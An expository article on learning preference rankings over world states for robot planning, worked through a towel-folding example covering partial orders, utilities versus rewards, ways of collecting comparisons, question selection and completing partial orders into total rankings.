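# Learning a preference ranking over world states from partial orders, and using it in place of action rewards in robot planning

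## States, preferences, utilities and rewards

A household robot that finds a towel on the floor could leave it alone, spread it on a table, fold it, or push it into a drawer. To choose, the robot needs to know which results its owner would prefer, as well as what its arms can do. Engineers usually express these preferences as a reward, a number that the robot receives at each step, and have the robot search for behaviour that gives a large total reward. They can also ask people which situations they prefer, build a ranking from the answers, and have the robot plan toward the highest-ranked situation it can reach.

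The ranking approach draws on economics and philosophy, where preference has long been studied, and on order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "comes before". Rewards come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour using numerical feedback. Several words have different meanings across these fields, and "value" causes the most confusion.

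### The towel and the robot

A world state is a description of how things are at one moment. *Key Concepts in RL*, OpenAI's teaching page on reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description and an observation as one that may leave things out. For example, a camera above a table records the top layer of a folded towel but misses the crease underneath. No robot has a complete description of a room, so in practice a designer picks the features that matter. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a survey of common sense in machine vision, treats the state of a scene as a collection of "fluents", an old term for features that change over time, such as whether a cup is empty or a door is locked.

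For the towel, two fluents are enough: where it lies and how it is folded. They give five states.

- C: crumpled on the floor
- F: flat on the table
- H: folded in half
- N: folded neatly
- S: stuffed unfolded in the drawer

The choice of features limits which preferences can be learned and used in planning. These five states leave out whether the towel is damp, so a neatly folded towel counts as N whether it is damp or dry, and an owner who cares about the difference cannot express that preference.

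An action is something the robot does that may change the state. Spreading the towel, for example, takes it from C to F. An action's result can be uncertain because cloth slips. Folding from F might produce H nine times in ten and otherwise leave the towel at F. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as "crumpled, spread, flat, fold, folded in half". A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state, and might include "if the towel is flat, fold it". A rule such as "if the last two folds failed, leave the towel alone" also depends on the history.

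Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, define these terms for a world with finitely many states, actions and steps. They bound the number of trajectories by multiplying the number of states by the number of actions and raising the product to the number of steps. With five states, four actions (leave, spread, fold, stuff) and three steps, the bound is 20³, or 8,000 trajectories. Most of those cannot happen, since no single action turns a stuffed towel into a neat one. Still, a fair part of the practical appeal of asking an owner about states is that five states make only ten pairs, while 8,000 trajectories would make about 32 million.

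### What the owner says

The owner of the towel judges that C is worse than F, F is worse than H, H is worse than N, and C is worse than S. The owner doesn't say how S compares with F, H or N.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) bases judgements like these on two comparisons, "better than" and "equal in value to", which together make up "at least as good as". This combined relation is a preorder if every state is at least as good as itself and the relation is transitive, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. A preorder allows ties between different states, as there would be if the owner also had a state T, folded in thirds, and thought it exactly as good as H. A partial order is a preorder that rules out such ties through antisymmetry, which requires that if x and y are each at least as good as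 the other, they are the same state. The owner's four judgements contain no ties, so they generate a partial order. Drago and colleagues apply these definitions to trajectories, but the definitions work for ranked items of any kind.

The owner never compared C with H directly, but C is worse than F and F is worse than H, so by transitivity C is worse than H. By the same reasoning, C and F are both worse than N. The owner has settled four of the ten pairs directly and three by implication, which leaves three open.

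The order can be drawn as a Hasse diagram with C at the bottom. One line rises from C through F and H to N, and a separate line rises from C to S. One state is better than another if a path leads up to it from the other without ever turning down. No such path joins S to F, H or N, so the order does not rank S against any of them. Nothing lies above N or S, so a robot instructed to "bring about the best state" could not identify a single best state from the owner's judgements.

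In a total order, one of any two different states is better than the other. A linear extension of a partial order is a total order that keeps all the original judgements and fills in the missing ones. Two linear extensions of the owner's order, from worst to best, are (C, S, F, H, N) and (C, F, H, N, S). Both agree with everything the owner said, but the first ranks the neat fold best and the second ranks the drawer best.

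### Silence is not a tie

Two states are incomparable when the preference relation neither ranks one above the other nor makes them equal. Incomparable states cannot always be treated as equal, as if the person did not mind which one happened. In the towel example, S is incomparable to both F and H, and the owner has said that F is worse than H. If S were equal to both, F and H would be equal to each other, which contradicts the owner's ranking.

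If two states are tied, any preference between one of them and a third state also applies to the other, but this doesn't hold if they are incomparable. For example, if T is exactly as good as H, and N is better than H, then N must also be better than T. But if S and F are incomparable, and N is better than F, we can't infer how N compares with S.

The owner may have said nothing about S for several reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts incomplete preferences by whether the person could complete them. There may be exactly one way to do so, because the person has a settled view but hasn't yet worked it out. For example, the owner may never have thought about drawers, but after a moment's reflection would rank S below F because stuffing creases the cloth. There may be several ways, with nothing yet to determine which one the person would arrive at. There may also be no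 way, for example if the owner has no common scale for comparing a stuffed towel, which leaves the room tidy but the towel creased, with a flat one, which does the reverse. The entry's own example is a choice between the deaths of two acquaintances and the death of a friend.

We cannot tell from the four judgements which of these is the case, and it is also possible that nobody asked the owner. If the owner has a view, another question would help fill the gap. Otherwise, whatever fills it comes from whoever built the ranking.

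Some gaps in a ranking are harmless because, according to the entry, someone who knows that she prefers one option to all the others does not need to rank the rest. If the owner said that she prefers N to everything else, and the robot could always produce a neat fold, how S ranks against F and H would never affect what the robot did. It would matter if the robot could spread towels and stuff drawers but could not fold. Which comparisons are worth having therefore depends partly on the robot's abilities.

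All of this assumes that preferences are transitive, but people's preferences are not always so. The standard counterexample in philosophy is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, yet the first and last are plainly not equally good. The same problem would arise with a row of towels, each with one more crease than the last. It does not arise in the towel example here, which has only five states and an owner whose judgements are consistent, but a large set of real comparisons may well contain such conflicts.

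### Utility functions

A utility function U(s) gives each state a number, with higher numbers for preferred states. For the four states on the main branch, U(C) = 0, U(F) = 1, U(H) = 2 and U(N) = 3 would work, as would 0, 1, 2 and 10 or any other four increasing numbers. When only the order matters, the utility is ordinal, and the numbers can be changed in any way that preserves their order.

A cardinal utility also measures the relative size of the gaps between states. Suppose the towel is at H and the robot can attempt one more fold, which has an even chance of reaching N or leaving the towel at F. If the utilities are 1 for F, 2 for H and 10 for N, the attempt has an expected utility of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, which is more than 2, so the robot should try. If H were 9 instead, the robot should not try, because 5.5 is less than what it already has. Both sets of numbers give the same order, and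 the owner has judged only which states are better, not by how much, so those judgements can't settle which set is right. The usual way to measure the gaps is to ask people to choose between gambles like this one, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s.

Any single number for S will be higher than, lower than or equal to the number for F, which implies a comparison the owner has not made. When the order is incomplete, a state the owner judges better must still have a higher number, but a higher number does not show that the owner judges the state better. Drago and colleagues give each alternative several numbers instead of one, so that missing comparisons remain visible.

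Zhu and colleagues stress that a utility function can correctly describe a person's preferences even if the person doesn't calculate with it or know about it.

### Rewards, returns and values

A reward is a number the robot receives at each step. It may depend on the state alone, R(s), as when the robot gets a point for each step the towel is off the floor. It may depend on the state and the action, R(s, a), as when lifting the towel from the floor gives a lower reward than lifting it from the table. It may also depend on the next state, R(s, a, s′), as when the robot gets a bonus for a fold only if the fold succeeds.

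The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Suppose a designer gives the robot a reward of −1 for every action, plus 10 for completing a neat fold or 7 for getting the towel into the drawer, and ends the job when either happens. Starting from C, the robot can spread, fold and fold again for a return of −1 − 1 + 9 = 7, or stuff the towel in the drawer at once for −1 + 7 = 6, so the neat fold has the higher return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return for the neat fold falls to −1 − 0.9 + 7.29 = 5.39, while the return for the drawer is still 6, so the robot stuffs the towel in the drawer. The designer's choice of rewards and γ determines whether the robot ends in N or S, although the owner never compared the two states.

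A value function gives the return that a robot can expect from a state onward under a particular policy. If the robot always folds, no fold fails and there is no discounting, the value is 7 at C, 8 at F and 9 at H. N is the owner's favourite state on the main branch but has the lowest value there, 0, because the job is over and no reward remains. If the robot instead stuffs whatever it finds, F and H both have a value of 6.

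Zhu and colleagues have this confusion in mind when they object that "value" in reinforcement learning does not reflect true human preference and depends heavily on the agent's actions. The towel example supports the point about actions, since the same flat towel was worth 8 under one policy and 6 under another. Whether the values reflect anyone's preferences depends more on where the rewards came from, and a designer could in principle base the rewards on the owner's judgements.

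The same research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed giving robots a separate utility of states. In *Learning Human Utility from Video Demonstrations for Deductive Planning in Robotics*, Shukla, He and colleagues (2017) split a robot's task into three parts: a utility learned from human preferences, which gives the reason to act; a causal model of how to reach each sub-goal; and the fine control of the motors. They tried this on a robot that folds clothes. Kingston and Egerstedt had already brought partial orders into research on human-robot interaction with *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders*, which used incomplete pairwise comparisons to work out what people mean by calling two things similar.

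The towel example raises two questions. The first is how to get a single ranking of all five states from four judgements that leave out some comparisons with S, and how much of that ranking would still come from the owner. The second is whether the robot should then maximise the utility of the state it brings about or the sum of rewards for the actions it takes along the way.

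## Collecting comparisons between states

Three of the ten pairs of towel states are still unranked, and a real home would have far more unranked pairs. An engineer can rank them by asking the owner, or by inferring the answers from what the owner does and how the house looks. Both methods produce data that mark one state as better than another, but the justification for the mark depends on the source.

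### Asking people directly

The simplest method is to show someone two states and ask which is better. Kingston and Egerstedt did this with photographs of nine apples and an audience of thirteen people. For each question, people saw two apples and an orange, and chose the apple that looked more like the orange. The pairs were picked at random from the 36 possible. Kingston and Egerstedt preferred pairs to scores from 1 to 10 because of "batch effects", meaning that people score consistently only among things they judge at about the same time. A 7 on Monday may not mean the same as a 7 on Friday. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that people also adjust their feedback to what they expect of a robot. They might praise a clumsy robot for a half-folded towel but be disappointed by the same result from a skilled one.

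Comparisons reduce these problems, but each one carries little information, as Bıyık (2022) stresses in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. A choice between two states has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit. Picking the best of four states gives up to two bits and settles three pairs. Ranking all four has 24 possible answers, so it gives up to 4.6 bits and settles all six pairs. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth and colleagues (2017) doubt whether people can reliably supply the extra information in a ranking.

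A partial ranking takes less work. Suppose the owner sorts 100 photographs into a good pile of 20, a middling pile of 60 and a bad pile of 20. Those 100 decisions order 2,800 of the 4,950 pairs, leaving only the pairs within each pile unordered. But the piles are a three-point scale, so batch effects can return if the owner sorts some photographs today and the rest next week.

The wording of the question also matters. Wirth and colleagues distinguish short-term preferences between states from long-term ones, which take into account what can happen next. In the long term, the owner might prefer F (flat on the table) to S (stuffed in the drawer) because a flat towel is only two folds from a neat one. But the same owner might choose the drawer if the robot were about to stop for the day. "Which would you rather come home to?" and "Which should the robot continue from?" can therefore get different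 answers, and mixing them would corrupt the ranking. Wirth and colleagues think whole trajectories are arguably the easiest to judge, since the labeller can see how they turn out. Asking only about finished states removes much of the difficulty of comparing states, because the owner has nothing to forecast.

Kingston and Egerstedt pooled the answers of all thirteen people, assuming that they held similar opinions. Pooling can fail even when each person is consistent. Suppose one member of a household ranks F above H above S, another ranks H above S above F, and a third ranks S above F above H. Two of the three prefer F to H, two prefer H to S, and two prefer S to F, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, and an engineer can only detect it by recording who gave each answer.

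### Choices in daily life

People also show their preferences through their choices. In *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2016) used colour and depth cameras to record people sitting down. They assumed that each person had chosen a nearly optimal seat and posture. For each scene, their software generated more than 4,000 other ways of sitting by placing seven typical poses in random positions and orientations, and simulated the forces on 14 parts of the body. The researchers labelled the observed choice as better than all the generated ones.

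One person thus provided thousands of comparisons by sitting down, without answering any questions. The method instead required reconstructing the rooms in three dimensions, labelling objects by hand and running the simulations. But all the comparisons for a scene have the same preferred state, so they don't directly rank the other states against each other. If a camera recorded the owner leaving a towel neatly folded, the same method would rank N above the other four states but leave the six pairs among those four unranked.

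Some of the labels may also be false. A randomly generated pose can be almost identical to the observed one, so Zhu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which it makes no sense to call worse. But a very different seat could still be labeled worse even if the person would have liked it more and hadn't noticed it. They included the effort of walking to each seat so that the system could account for someone choosing a chair because it was close. They checked the results by asking four people to rank the system's highest-scoring poses and comparing those rankings with the system's own. This small test leaves nearly all of the "worse" labels unchecked.

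Ordinary behaviour is generally ambiguous evidence of what a person prefers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that false beliefs and biases often make it impossible to identify one set of preferences from a few actions. An owner who stuffs a towel into a drawer may want it kept there, or may be late for work.

Deliberate demonstrations are somewhat clearer, because the person means them as examples. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) treats a good demonstration as better than anything the robot does itself, and a deliberately bad one as worse. Brown, Ek and Mullins had to relax this rule in one test environment, where the robot's own attempts could easily be as bad as the bad demonstrations. Their experiments used demonstrations and preferences that a computer generated from a known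 reward, so the results don't show how often people mislabel.

### The order of frames in a video

A video of someone doing a chore shows many states in a known order. If the person is making progress, later frames should show better states, so the engineer can label pairs of frames without asking anyone to compare them. Rank2Reward, a method for training robots from video, relies on this idea. A 30-second clip at 30 frames a second has 900 frames and so 404,550 pairs, although most neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

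Labeling later video frames as better typically goes wrong when a step makes things worse before they get better. Suppose the owner finds a towel badly folded in half (H), shakes it out flat (F), folds it in half again (H) and finishes with a neat fold (N). Marking the later frame as better in each of the six pairs gives four correct labels, one that compares H with itself, and one that ranks F above H, contrary to the owner's judgement. Comparing only the first and last frames would avoid the error but yield just one comparison from the whole video.

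A system can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. If the owner always steps out of view at the end, the system may learn to treat an empty room as a sign of a well-folded towel. Filming the chore in several rooms, with several people, would make such coincidences less likely.

Later states can also be worse than earlier ones. Wirth and colleagues describe work on a robot that followed another robot by sight. Without a good policy, the follower drifted off course, so the researchers treated earlier states as better than later ones. Whether states improve or worsen over time is an assumption about the task, and someone has to check it before using the labels.

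### The state of a home

Even before the robot does anything, the state of a home also gives evidence of what its owner wants. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, its owner has probably been walking around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats the state the robot finds as if the owner had chosen it from all the states the home could have been in.

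Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for small grid worlds. They give each state a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. They assume that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived and tended to choose actions that led to higher scores. For a given set of weights θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state s₀:

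p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

It then adjusts the weights to maximise the probability of s₀. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of her likely routes would have gone through the vase, so an intact vase is evidence for weights that penalise breakage.

When the robot was given Alice's starting point, this worked in four of five test worlds. In one of the four, the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket and harvested more. In the fifth, the robot smashed a vase. The vase stood far from Alice's route, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. Assuming that Alice might have started anywhere solved the problem, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

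The results also depend on T, the amount of time the algorithm assumes Alice had. If T is much longer than the time she really had, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cared about it, but the two apples become evidence that she hardly wanted apples. The algorithm also inferred spurious preferences. It gave carpets a small positive weight because the paths to the door usually crossed them.

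A robot can collect the data by observing a home once, but to interpret it, the robot needs a model of how the home changes by itself and through people's actions. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) illustrates this with a vase. Keeping a vase intact takes some effort, so an intact vase is evidence of what its owner wants. But a vase gathers dust whatever its owner wants, so the dust is little evidence of the owner's preferences. Similarly, neatly folded towels are good evidence because towels don't fold themselves, whereas a crumpled towel on the floor may have fallen there. The typical error is to mistake neglect for approval. Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge that their method would not infer from a messy room that its owner wants it clean.

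### Vision-language models as judges

By 2025, engineers could also get comparisons from a vision-language model, a program trained on images and text. The engineer supplies two photographs and a description of the goal, such as "a neatly folded towel", and the model selects the photograph that is closer to it. Comparing thousands of pairs this way takes computing time rather than the owner's time.

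The approach assumes that the sentence describes what the owner wants and that the model judges neatness as the owner would. Either assumption can fail for an owner with unusual habits. The model can also miss a small crease or favour whichever photograph comes first. Repeating each question with the photographs swapped will reveal an order effect, but it won't correct a wrong standard of neatness, because the model will apply the same standard each time. The engineer needs at least a sample of the owner's answers to measure how often the model agrees with them.

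### Equal, incomparable and unasked

For each pair of states, it is useful to record whether the person prefers one, considers them equal, cannot compare them, or has not been asked. In the last three cases there is no recorded preference for either state, but only a tie gives both the same rank. Asking about a pair is most likely to help when the person has not been asked about it yet.

Some standard definitions don't distinguish equal pairs from incomparable ones. Wirth and colleagues, for example, call two options "indifferent" whenever neither is preferred to the other. Software that treats "indifferent" as "equal" would tie S with both F and H, which the owner's ranking rules out.

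A form with only two buttons loses even more. Suppose the owner cannot compare S with F, H or N, and guesses the answers to all three questions. Of the eight possible sets of guesses, four contradict the owner's existing order of F below H below N and create a cycle, for example by putting S above N but below H. The other four produce a consistent ranking that the owner doesn't hold, which is arguably worse because nothing in the data would reveal the problem.

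Kingston and Egerstedt offered no tie option and assumed that the answers contained no cycles. Brown and colleagues store each answer as a separate partial order of two items, so the data can include contradictory answers. Fitting still works despite the contradictions, but if the form had no "cannot compare" option, the data can't show which pairs people would have marked that way.

Forcing a choice between two states can help, but only if the person has at least a slight preference. When "equal" is an option, people in a hurry may press it to get through the questions. Without that option, someone who slightly prefers F to S may reveal it by choosing F in seven of ten repetitions.

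Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, tested an "About Equal" button with simulated users. In their model, the probability that a user prefers option 1, with reward R₁, to option 2, with reward R₂, is

1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁)),

where δ is the smallest difference the user can perceive. The formula for preferring option 2 is the same with R₁ and R₂ swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 1, the value they used, two equally good options get that answer 46% of the time, and options three units apart get it 10% of the time. The button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result and adds that the "About Equal" answers may themselves have helped the learning, since they carry information.

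The simulated users had a single reward for each option, so two options could seem equal to them but never impossible to compare. A real owner torn between a tidy room and an uncreased towel might press the same button as one who sees no difference, and the model would wrongly conclude that the two states were close in value. A follow-up question comparing H and S can help catch this. If S and F are equal, as the owner said, H should beat S, because H beats F. An owner who can't choose between H and S probably didn't mean "equal" the first time.

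### Describing the states

Before collecting any answers, the engineer has to decide how to represent states to the person and to the learning system. Symbols such as F and N are easy to put into words, and an answer about one applies wherever that symbol applies. But symbols have no built-in similarity to each other, so the system can't use a ranking of five towel states to infer where a sixth belongs.

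Features allow judgements to carry over to new states. Kingston and Egerstedt described each apple by 15 measurements, including colour, width and stem length, and their fitted ranking used only five of them, with the greatest weight on the amount of green. But the audience saw photographs, so if anyone judged by something outside the 15 measurements, such as speckled skin, the fit would have put weight on whichever measurements happened to vary with it. Leaving out important features can also produce bad rankings. When Zhu and colleagues used only the forces on the body, their system gave high scores to people lying on desks and even upside down. Adding distances and orientations relative to the furniture removed those poses.

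Images leave out less than hand-chosen features do, and they save the engineer from having to choose features. They also include irrelevant details such as the wallpaper and the time of day, so the system needs more comparisons to learn what matters. Photographs don't show whether a towel is damp, so if the owner judges by touch and the robot by sight, two identical images can have opposite labels.

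### Choosing the questions

A set of n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five states have 10 pairs and 100 states have 4,950. If the owner takes ten seconds to answer each question, comparing all 4,950 pairs would take nearly 14 hours. Sorting the states requires far fewer questions, because the other answers follow from transitivity. One hundred states have 100! possible orders, and each answer at best halves the number remaining, so any method needs at least log₂(100!) questions in the worst case, or 525 after rounding up. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 573, which would take about an hour and a half.

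These figures assume reliable answers and a total order. If each answer is right nine times in ten, about 52 of 525 will be wrong. Asking every question three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to about 3% if the errors are independent, but it triples the number of questions. Incomparable states can increase the number even more. If the owner could compare none of the 100 states, no answer would imply any other, so establishing this would take all 4,950 questions.

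Questions chosen at random, like those about the apples, can be wasted on pairs whose order already follows from earlier answers. For the towel, the useful questions are about S, which could rank below F, between F and H, between H and N, or above N. If the owner has a complete ranking and the robot considers these four positions equally likely, the robot learns more by comparing S with H than with F. The comparison with H divides the positions evenly and gives one bit of information, compared with only 0.81 bits for the one-to-three split from F.

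That changes if the owner finds some questions harder than others. Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest information gain,

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | preferences),

where H, in this formula only, stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences, and it is large when the person is likely to hesitate or guess. If the owner answers the question about S and the half-folded towel correctly only 90% of the time, its gain drops from 1 bit to 0.53. If the owner never errs on the question about S and the flat towel, it still gives 0.81 bits, and the robot should ask it first.

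An older method, volume removal, ignores how hard a question is for the person to answer. It picks the question whose answer will, on average, remove the most probability from the robot's hypotheses about the person's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the person two identical options is an optimal question by this standard. The person can only guess, so either answer halves the probability of every hypothesis. That is the most a question can remove on average, but the hypotheses' relative probabilities stay the same, so the robot learns nothing. The method works in practice because the computer's search usually stops at a different question that is only locally optimal.

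Bıyık and colleagues then compared the two methods with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they could more often tell the options in these questions apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them (p < 0.05).

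The participants ranked the relevant features beforehand, which probably made their answers more consistent than an ordinary household's would be. They also compared trajectories and had to choose one each time. The formula applies equally to finished states, but the study doesn't show how much easier questions about them would become.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer sets the minimum information, in bits, that each question must provide, and the robot stops when no remaining question would meet its minimum. With a minimum of 0.6 bits, the robot would still ask about S and the flat towel, but would not begin with the harder question about the half-folded one. The designer still has to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of the owner's time.

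## Completing a partial order into a total ranking

The owner's four judgements determine the order of seven of the ten pairs of towel states. Asking more questions might determine the other three, but that takes time, and sometimes the owner has no answer. If the robot needs one ranking of all five states, someone has to decide where S, the towel stuffed in the drawer, goes among F, H and N.

For simplicity, we assume that every judgement is correct. Handling mistaken answers requires fitting a utility function to noisy comparisons. The engineer works out everything the judgements imply, merges states that count as equal, lists the total rankings that are still possible, and chooses one. The first three steps use only logic, but the choice requires an assumption about the owner, and different reasonable assumptions lead to different rankings.

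### Working out what the judgements imply

The engineer first computes the transitive closure by adding every comparison that follows by transitivity. In the towel example, this adds the three pairs that the owner ranked only implicitly.

Answers of the form "at least as good as" can form a circle. If the owner thinks T (folded in thirds) is at least as good as H, and H at least as good as T, the two are equal and the engineer can merge them into one item. Longer circles work the same way. In the post *Toy model piece #1*, from a series on turning people's partial preferences into utility functions, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines someone who feels that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Because the coast is a loop, every city is at least as good as every other, so they all become one item.

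Merging the states in a circle makes sense only if the answers allowed for ties. "Better than" judgements that form a circle contradict each other, and merging them discards information. In the household whose majority preferred F to H, H to S and S to F, merging would make all three states equal, although every member had a strict ranking. If someone recorded by mistake that C is better than N, that single error would put C, F, H and N in a circle, and merging would reduce the owner's whole main branch to one item.

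### Listing the possible rankings

To list the linear extensions, the engineer picks a state with nothing below it, puts it in the lowest free place, removes it, and does the same with the states that are left, following up every possible choice. Chan and Pak (2023), in *Linear extensions of finite posets*, give the matching formula for e(P), the number of linear extensions of a partial order P:

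e(P) = Σ e(P − x)

The sum runs over the states x that have nothing below them, and P − x is the order without x. For the towel, only C qualifies at first. The next place can go to S or F. If it goes to S, then F, H and N must follow in that order. If it goes to F, the engineer chooses between S and H, and so on. There are four rankings, from worst to best:

- C, S, F, H, N
- C, F, S, H, N
- C, F, H, S, N
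- C, F, H, N, S

This procedure never gets stuck, because a finite partial order always has a state with nothing below it. Otherwise, we could keep stepping down forever without repeating a state. So every partial order on finitely many states has at least one linear extension. Edward Szpilrajn published a proof for infinite sets in 1930.

A total order on finitely many states also has a utility function, because we can number the states from worst to best. *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, a response to Armstrong's post, notes that a total order on any countable set has one too. A set is countable if we can list its members one after another.

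Finding one linear extension is therefore quick, and standard software does it by topological sorting. But the software breaks ties by its own rule. Suppose it always takes the available state whose label comes first in the alphabet. For the towel it would return C, F, H, N, S. This ranking would agree with everything the owner said, but the robot would stuff every towel in the drawer because S is late in the alphabet.

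There can be far too many rankings consistent with a partial order to list them all before choosing one, even though doing so seems fairer. When the owner sorted 100 photographs into piles of 20, 60 and 20, any order within each pile was possible, which left 20! × 60! × 20!, or about 5 × 10¹¹⁸, rankings.

The piles make linear extensions easy to count, but counting them is hard for partial orders in general. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Dittmer and Pak (2018) proved in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* that counting remains #P-complete even for orders with only two levels. An owner could produce such an order by comparing some photographs of messy rooms with some photographs of tidy ones and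 making no other comparisons.

This matters less in practice. Chan and Pak point out that linear extensions are easy to count for many special kinds of partial order, and for the others an engineer can work from a random sample of linear extensions. With 100 states and 10,000 independent draws, the standard error of a state's average position is at most about half a place.

### Averaging the rankings

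One natural way to choose is to treat all the linear extensions as equally likely and rank each state by its average position. *An efficient data structure for counting all linear extensions of a poset* (2017) gives the average rank of a state a among n states as

average rank of a = Σ k · p(k), for k from 1 to n,

where p(k) is the share of linear extensions that put a in place k. S is in places 2, 3, 4 and 5 once each, so its average is 14/4 = 3.5. H is in place 4 twice and place 3 twice, so its average is also 3.5. The full list, counting from the worst, is C 1, F 2.25, H 3.5, S 3.5 and N 4.75. The stuffed towel ties with the towel folded in half.

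Comparing pairs leads to the same result. S is above F in three of the four rankings, above H in two and above N in one. *The Polytope of Probability Functions on a Finite Poset* (2025) uses these shares as probabilities and discusses Kislitsyn's 1968 conjecture, still unproved, that any finite partial order that is not total contains a pair for which the share lies between one third and two thirds. If the conjecture is true, an engineer who can still reach the owner can always ask a question that rules out at least a third of the remaining rankings, whatever the answer. For the towel, the pair to ask about is S and H.

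The average can also be interpreted in terms of utilities. Suppose we give each of the five states a random number between 0 and 1 and discard every set that contradicts the owner's preferences. Five states have 120 possible orders, and four of them agree with the owner, so one set in 30 remains. In general, the remaining share is e(P)/n!, a result Chan and Pak attribute to Richard Stanley. Across the remaining sets, the average of each state's number is its mean position divided by six, which is 0.58 for both S and H.

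So ranking by mean position amounts to assuming that, before the owner stated any preferences, every set of utilities on that scale was equally likely. This is a substantive claim about owners, although it sounds neutral. It implies that an owner is as likely to prefer a half-folded towel as one in the drawer, whereas most people who fold their towels probably prefer the drawer.

### Armstrong's equal gaps

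*Toy model piece #1* gets to a utility function without listing any rankings. Armstrong looks only at neighbouring pairs, where y is better than x and no state lies between them. These pairs are the lines of the Hasse diagram, and the towel has four: C–F, F–H, H–N and C–S. He then chooses the utilities that minimise

Σ (U(y) − U(x))²

over all neighbouring pairs, under three constraints. A better state may not have a lower utility than a worse one. The gaps must add up to twice the number of neighbouring pairs, which fixes the scale. And the utilities must add up to zero, which fixes the starting point.

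For the towel, the four gaps must add up to 8. The sum of their squares is smallest when the gaps are equal, so each gap is 2 and the sum of squares is 16. Gaps of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would give 18. F and S are each one gap above C, so they tie.

| State | Mean position | Armstrong's utility |
|---|---|---|
| C, crumpled on the floor | 1 | −2.8 |
| F, flat on the table | 2.25 | −0.8 |
| H, folded in half | 3.5 | 1.2 |
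| N, folded neatly | 4.75 | 3.2 |
| S, stuffed in the drawer | 3.5 | −0.8 |

Both columns are consistent with all seven pairs that the owner settled. They differ on S, because the owner said only that it is better than C. Averaging spreads S evenly over all the places it could occupy, which puts it in the middle of the main branch. Armstrong's method treats "S is better than C" as one standard-sized step. A robot that can fold a towel once but not twice should therefore fold it in half under Armstrong's numbers, but under mean positions it might as well use the drawer.

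One more answer makes the two methods agree. If the owner adds that S is worse than N, three rankings remain possible, and the mean positions of F, S and H are 2.33, 3 and 3.67. In Armstrong's method, there are now two routes from C to N, one with three gaps and one with two. Both routes must cover the same distance, so the gaps on the shorter route are wider, and S lands halfway between F and H. Both methods then give C, F, S, H, N. The owner still hasn't compared S with F or H, so the agreement comes from similarities between the two formulas.

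In both columns, the gaps along the main branch are also equal, though the owner gave no information about their sizes. In the earlier example, the robot has a towel at H and can try one more fold, with an even chance of reaching N or ending up back at F. With mean positions, the attempt is worth (2.25 + 4.75)/2 = 3.5, the same as staying at H. With Armstrong's utilities, both options are worth 1.2. A robot that used either column to decide about gambles would therefore be relying on an artefact of how the ranking was completed.

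Armstrong's method can also erase a preference that the owner stated, because its constraint forbids giving a better state a lower utility but allows an equal one. This doesn't happen in the towel example, but thirteen states are enough to produce it. Suppose two states, A and B, lie between a worst state and a best state, and B is better than A. Three more states lie between the worst and A, three lie between B and the best, and the owner compared the last three only with the worst and the best. The states within each group of three are unranked against each other. The three short routes from worst to best, through the last group, pull the utilities of the worst and best states so close together that the gap between A and B shrinks to zero. An engineer can prevent this by requiring some minimum gap ε between a state and any better one, as Drago and colleagues do when they fit utilities to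 total orders.

### What happens when the description changes

Suppose the designer has the robot recognise one more state, G, folded a third of the way over, which the owner ranks between F and H. This adds no information about drawers, but it changes the ranking. There are now five linear extensions, and the mean position is 4 for S and 4.6 for H, so H ranks above S instead of tying with it.

The designer could equally have added a state between H and N, perhaps a second fold with uneven edges. H would then have a mean position of 3.4 and S would still have 4, so the stuffed towel would rank above H. Mean position always puts S at the middle of the main branch above C, and adding states to one half of the branch moves the middle. The designer's choice of which folds to distinguish therefore affects how the stuffed towel ranks against them, probably without the designer realizing it.

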